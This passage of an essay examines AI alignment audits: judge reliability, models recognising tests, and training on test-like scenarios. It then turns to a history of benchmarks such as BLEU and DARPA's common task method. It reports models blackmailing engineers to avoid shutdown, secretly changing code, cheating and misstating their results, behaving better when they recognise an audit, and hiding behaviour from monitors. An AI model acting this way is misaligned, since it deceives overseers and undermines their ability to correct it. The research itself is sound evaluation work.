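At that rate, a model would misbehave about 8,000 times in a million similar situations. The real uncertainty is greater, because each seed appears twice and no calculation covers situations outside the seeds. After the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more kinds of failure in new simulations. In some, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

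### Checking the judge against human readers

Judge models are known to favour certain writing styles and their own output, so researchers need to compare the models' scores with human judgements. Anthropic's announcement of Petri gives no figure for how well its judge agrees with humans. It recommends that people read the transcripts the judge ranks as most concerning, which exposes false alarms but is less likely to reveal misbehaviour the judge missed. Petri 2.0 uses three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should reduce any bias towards one company's models, although the judges may share other errors.

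In later work on making Petri more realistic, researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings on a single dimension, whether the target showed signs of recognising a test. As a result, they had the judge score one dimension at a time and used the two judge models that agreed most closely with the human ratings. Spotting a remark such as "this looks like a test" is probably easier than deciding whether a model has deceived someone, so the judge's deception scores need a separate comparison with human ratings.

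Human readers can be wrong too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a separate set of tests in which models could cheat by taking a shortcut. The automated graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right and that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

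### Scores in safety reports and in Kaplan's argument

When Anthropic released Petri, it called the demonstration "both very provisional and extremely valuable" and expected users to refine the metrics. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it reports on its testing in a system card that accompanies each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to a separate risk report for the overall assessment.

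Kaplan used audit scores for a different purpose, to support his argument that a cap on pretraining would lead to riskier reinforcement learning. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps alignment, he published misaligned-behaviour scores for four models that had entered the later stages of training together. 机器之心 reports the values, where lower is better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misaligned behaviour |
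|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The order is the one Kaplan's argument predicts. Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. But the differences are small. If the scores are averages on the judge's scale from 1 to 10, the best and worst models are 0.52 points apart out of a possible 9.

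Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

General capability is another possible explanation. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability across models, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Audit scores may also rise with capability, since a more capable model is less likely to misread a complicated scenario and do harm by mistake. The four Claude models differ in capability as well as in pretraining, so their scores cannot separate the two explanations.

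### Models that recognise a test

A little arithmetic shows how awareness of being tested can distort an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

If a later version recognises 60% of them, the rate is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

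The audit result has improved by more than a third, but the model would behave no better in real use.

*Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a research note from METR, used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. This is more worrying than a general ability to recognise tests, because a model that can pick out alignment tests could behave unusually well in those alone, and its capability scores would show no sign of the change.

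Reinforcement learning may contribute to the trend. OpenAI studied capability-focused training of o3 and newer models. Over some runs, the models reasoned more about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

Anthropic also looks for test awareness that a model does not put into words. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge rates the findings. A rating of 6 or more out of 10 means the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

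cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. In the example above, a reader would know that the model had recognised 60% of the scenarios but not the two rates of misbehaviour, and so could not correct the score.

Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. peralice took a honeypot that Fable 5.2 often fell for and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* found the same general pattern with honeypots in four real codebases. The researchers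 had given the models goals to pursue, such as promoting mechanical pencils. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, though some still fell for the honeypots.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It covered long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest in models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might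 continue past the warning it is being tested on.

So awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. For Fable 5.2, peralice's result makes it more likely that the audit overstated the model's safety, but Kaplan's four scores alone are not enough to determine whether it did.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by making the simulations more believable. The company rewrote seeds with more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for revision. Together, the changes lowered the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone lowered it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

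Some signs of a test have to stay, because many scenarios must give the target unusual authority or contradictory goals to provoke the behaviour under study. Greater realism also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had simply missed the opportunity, which now came later in the conversation, surrounded by routine material. The lower scores in those cases did not reflect better judgement.

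### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the company's first attempt to correct this in later models, which was to train a model on scenarios like the ones it had failed.

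Researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI did not act unethically. They measured the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about that test in its pretraining data.

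| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though every one showed an AI refusing a very similar temptation. Selecting the examples with the reward model Anthropic used at the time worked even worse. The rate fell much further when the responses explained the ethical reasons for the choice. The researchers generated these responses by adding instructions to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training.

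Training on test-like scenarios made the problem look almost solved on Anthropic's test, but it did not reduce misaligned behaviour in automated audits that the team had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The advice data consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The model itself was not in that position and used no tools. An advice dataset about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest test-like set produced the same improvement on the honeypots, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. The quality of the advice mattered, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which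 Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

This is the most direct experiment so far on turning an alignment test into a training signal. The team deliberately trained models on cases like those in the test, then used another measure to check whether behaviour had improved more widely. Most evidence about audit scores comes from finished models that differ in many ways, but these models shared a starting point and differed mainly in their training data.

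The experiment does not show exactly why the advice carried over. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone. Their honeypot results support this, but the advice data also covered different situations from the test, so greater variety may explain part of its success in the audit. Teaching principles through a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%.

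Anthropic used test-like scenarios in training two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models did. Sonnet 4.5 also had the best overall score in Petri's first demonstration. It may well have been the best of the models available at the time, since the models that behaved better came later. Still, readers of an audit score need to know how closely the model's training resembled the audit.

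Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would raise a model's scores on publicly available safety benchmarks. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, and repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked the scores. In one example from Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents tried to reduce privacy violations on three benchmarks at once.

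The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in Petri audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. General capability stayed largely the same, so a gain in capability, the problem Ren and colleagues identified, cannot easily explain the improvement.

The two sets of results are compatible. Chen and colleagues worked on well-defined failures and used several benchmarks for each, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test. Kutasov and colleagues also think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak. They object to doing so when the test cases are examples of a much broader failure, because training may then fix those cases without fixing the broader failure.

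Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Audits can also influence models without such training, as popular benchmarks do. Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets partly by their audit scores, and a company that does this for every new model will gradually favour methods that suit its audit. To find out whether its models have improved as much as their scores, the company would need scenarios that played no part in those choices, or evidence from real use.

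## Why researchers came to rely on these numbers

Researchers relied on most of these numbers before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Low cost is part of the reason, but it does not explain why a whole field settles on the same score, or keeps it after better ones appear. Historians and sociologists try to explain this through the behaviour of funders, organisers and competitors. American research on speech recognition and translation is a good test of their ideas, because several of the people involved have described what happened.

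### The common task method

In 1966 a committee led by John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the American government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes to turn water into gasoline. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher, Liberman (2010) explains Pierce's complaint that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures.

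Funders had little basis for judging the research they paid for. Jelinek recalls that ARPA's six-year speech project of the 1970s was declared a success because it had "met its goals". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews, archives and publication data, describes programme managers at DARPA (ARPA's later name) who lacked the expertise to assess AI research. They instead watched how nervous the speakers looked and how other grant holders reacted.

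DARPA tried another approach when Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986. Every team received the same training data, an outside organiser tested all the systems on the same unseen material, and everyone agreed in advance on one automatic score. This became known as the common task method. Koch and Peterson credit another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with proposing it in 1985. Liberman traces it to Jelinek's group at IBM, which already compared algorithms on fixed test sets and wanted to share the cost of dictionaries and text collections.

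The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A statistical system from the company BBN transcribed slightly more words correctly than a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed statistical methods as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. Counting correct words did settle it, even though this crude measure treated trivial and important words alike.

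According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), sceptics in government at first doubted that measurement could rescue a hopeless project, and researchers felt that being tested put them back in first grade. But researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups took part in the evaluations without funding.

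Liberman gives several reasons for the method's success. Newcomers could join easily because the organisers supplied a defined task and the data. Researchers came to share goals and assumptions, and DARPA could show steady progress to those who controlled its budget, even without a commercial product. Small improvements could also accumulate. If researchers cut errors by 10% a year, only about 12% of the original errors would remain after 20 years (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A 10% improvement is hard to notice in a demonstration, and laboratories that test on different recordings cannot compare improvements of that size.

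### How NIST established BLEU

IBM researchers presented BLEU at a DARPA meeting in July 2001, a year before their conference paper. DARPA then commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool based on BLEU, and this tool became the main measure for DARPA's translation programme.

NIST compared BLEU with human ratings on four collections of machine translations (Doddington, 2002, *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*). The correlations were above 0.90 except for the fluency of translations from Japanese, perhaps because those systems were very similar in quality. In the newest collection, from Chinese, people had rated the six commercial systems but none of the nine research systems. This was a serious gap because the programme was adopting BLEU to guide research systems.

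Doddington also tested a variant that gives more weight to rare word sequences. Its scores were more stable than BLEU's on all four collections and agreed better with ratings of how well a translation conveyed the meaning. NIST chose the variant, yet by 2005 NIST was publishing "official BLEU-4 scores". BLEU's performance in NIST's own comparison therefore does not by itself explain why it became the standard.

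The NIST (2005) evaluation plan shows how convenient automatic scoring had become. Teams received 100 news stories in Arabic, Chinese or both by email on 9 May and had until 13 May to return their systems' translations. A program then scored each entry and usually returned the result within minutes. Human ratings came only after a workshop in June, where every team had to discuss its methods. Anyone could download the scoring tool for free or submit translations of earlier test sets at any time.

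Official reports made BLEU more prominent. NIST (2006) acknowledged that no single metric captured every aspect of performance, and had also used three other automatic metrics and human judges. But the public version of the results included only BLEU scores, and BLEU was still the official metric in the NIST (2008) results.

Other organisers chose different measures. NIST's *Past Projects* describes yearly evaluations for another DARPA programme, GALE, that counted the edits needed to make a translation fluent and accurate. At WMT in 2009, Koehn, Callison-Burch and Schroeder reminded participants that the official measure was human ranking of sentences, although they sent out BLEU scores first. Yet almost all of the 769 translation papers that Marie and colleagues later reviewed used BLEU. NIST's backing helps explain how BLEU became established, but authors kept using it even where organisers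 preferred another measure. They had a practical reason, since they could compare a new BLEU score with those in earlier papers.

### Numbers in place of trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders do not trust their judgement. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. Powerful opponents and rival agencies challenged its decisions, which pushed it to develop standard procedures for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and other projects. Experts in more secure positions could rely more on discretion.

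The early DARPA contests fit this account closely. Pierce had accused speech researchers of deceiving their funders, and an automatic score on unseen recordings made it hard to deceive them. Porter's argument also helps explain the appeal of a shared limit on pretraining loss. Competing AI companies have little reason to trust one another's assurances about safety, so a number that outsiders can check looks attractive.

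Porter's argument that distrust creates a demand for numbers is harder to apply to information retrieval, the study of search systems. Church and Hestness say its researchers had promoted shared tests since the 1960s. At one time, almost everyone at the field's main conference was a student of Gerard Salton or Karen Spärck Jones, or a student of one of their students. Such a close community should have been able to rely on personal trust, but its reviewers gave good marks to papers with good numbers, whichever school they came from. In computational linguistics, rival schools distrusted one another and reviewers favoured papers from their own side, which suggests that distrust can also prevent people from agreeing on a number.

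Outside pressure did not lead interpretability researchers to rank sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity either. They probably chose these measures because training already produced both figures. Porter's theory also does more to explain why people want some number than why they choose a particular one, such as BLEU instead of NIST's variant.

### Rankings that change behaviour

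The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happens after a number gains authority. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they examined how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools moved money towards things that would raise their rank, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some found ways to improve their figures without improving the education they offered. The rankings could also be self-fulfilling, because a school's past rank influenced its reputation, which counted towards its next rank.

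Machine-learning researchers and companies responded to scores much as the law schools did. Koch and Peterson report that a record benchmark result gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major conferences. An author whose reviewers expect BLEU has good reason to report it, and each new paper that does so strengthens the expectation. Some companies responded to the Chatbot Arena ranking by testing many private versions of a model on it.

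Espeland and Sauder's account explains how a score keeps its authority better than it explains how the score first gains it. It also doesn't establish whether the changed behaviour will do harm. Law schools could raise some of their figures through accounting, but a speech team could correctly transcribe more words of an unseen recording only by recognising more speech. Church and Hestness recall that Och's method of tuning on BLEU disturbed researchers, who expected it to find bad translations with high scores. Church and Hestness judge that the method worked remarkably well.

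### How benchmarks helped deep learning win

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking narrowed AI research by making accuracy count for more than other qualities. For example, early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data had a visible advantage. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables that reported only accuracy.

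In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Its basic design resembled a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000 and ran on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson counted publications on deep learning and four other approaches in a collection of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning surged from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat even as the field grew. Koch and Peterson argue that when record scores get papers published, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the current winner.

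Benchmarks alone cannot have caused the field to narrow to one family of methods, because several families had competed on them for 25 years without one taking over. Koch and Peterson also point to large datasets, faster chips and money from companies such as Google and Facebook. Other methods could not make equally good use of the new data and chips. Koch and Peterson's publication counts show that the field narrowed, but not how much less it would have narrowed if research had been judged another way.

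The same contest can also be seen as a defence against narrowness. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it achieved striking results on a benchmark they understood. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years. This fits Koch and Peterson's own account of 1987, when another unfashionable method recovered because of its score. A common score can help an unfashionable method gain acceptance, but it can then make it harder for the next one to attract researchers.

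The shift to industry also weakened the role of the outside organiser in the common task method. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which those who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them. DARPA had its own interests but did not enter the contests. An AI company that runs an alignment audit on its own model may choose the scenarios, the judge and the time of release.

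### Metrics and reward models as separate fields

Reward-model research seems to have drawn little on the long experience with BLEU and its successors, although reward models and evaluation metrics do nearly the same job. For *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) collected up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for terms typical of each field. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work in their own field, compared with 15–20% for metrics papers.

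These figures are rough, because a keyword such as "policy" can appear in many kinds of paper. Without a comparison with other neighbouring fields, it is also hard to tell whether 10% is unusually low. But Gehrmann also tried each field's tools on the other's benchmarks. In one test, the task was to pick which of two translations people had rated higher, using difficult pairs from a reward-model benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

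| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The benchmark's creators had concluded that hard translations needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. One such metric, COMETKiwi, was three years old and less than a fiftieth the size of Aya, yet it did best on translation into Chinese and nearly matched Aya on translation into German. It was clearly worst on translation into English, and its average of 68% was below GPT-4o's 72%. The result shows that the benchmark's creators had left out a competitive method that takes little compute, but not that metrics are better overall.

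In the other test, language models had to decide whether an article supported a summary of it. Their answers correlated with human judgements at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a specialised metric that had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. The language models were prompted to act as judges, rather than trained on preferences as reward models are. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text.

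Researchers may have met the same problems more than once partly because the fields were separate. Translation researchers had documented the dangers of optimising a metric before reward models became popular. But separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers who trained early reward models tested for over-optimisation themselves, and other developers have kept relying on scores they knew were flawed.

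### The case for a flawed common score

Church and Hestness worry that "mindless metrics" have replaced insight in many papers, but they would not go back to the earlier period, when, in their account, researchers often argued without evidence and personalities mattered more than facts. They consider BLEU far better than the translation metrics that preceded it. A fair assessment compares a flawed score with what people would otherwise have used, which was often a senior researcher's opinion or a selected demonstration.

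*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes a similar point about test data. Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online and competed on them repeatedly. It says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The history of speech recognition supports this view, though the score used there counted transcription errors directly, so it measured something closer to what users wanted than BLEU or pretraining loss does.

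Replacing a common score also prevents researchers from comparing new results directly with old ones unless someone reruns the old systems, many of which may no longer be available. An author who switches alone loses the comparison that reviewers expect, even if most reviewers would prefer the new metric. An organiser can change the rules for all the teams in its own programme at once, as the GALE evaluations did, but not for researchers outside it.
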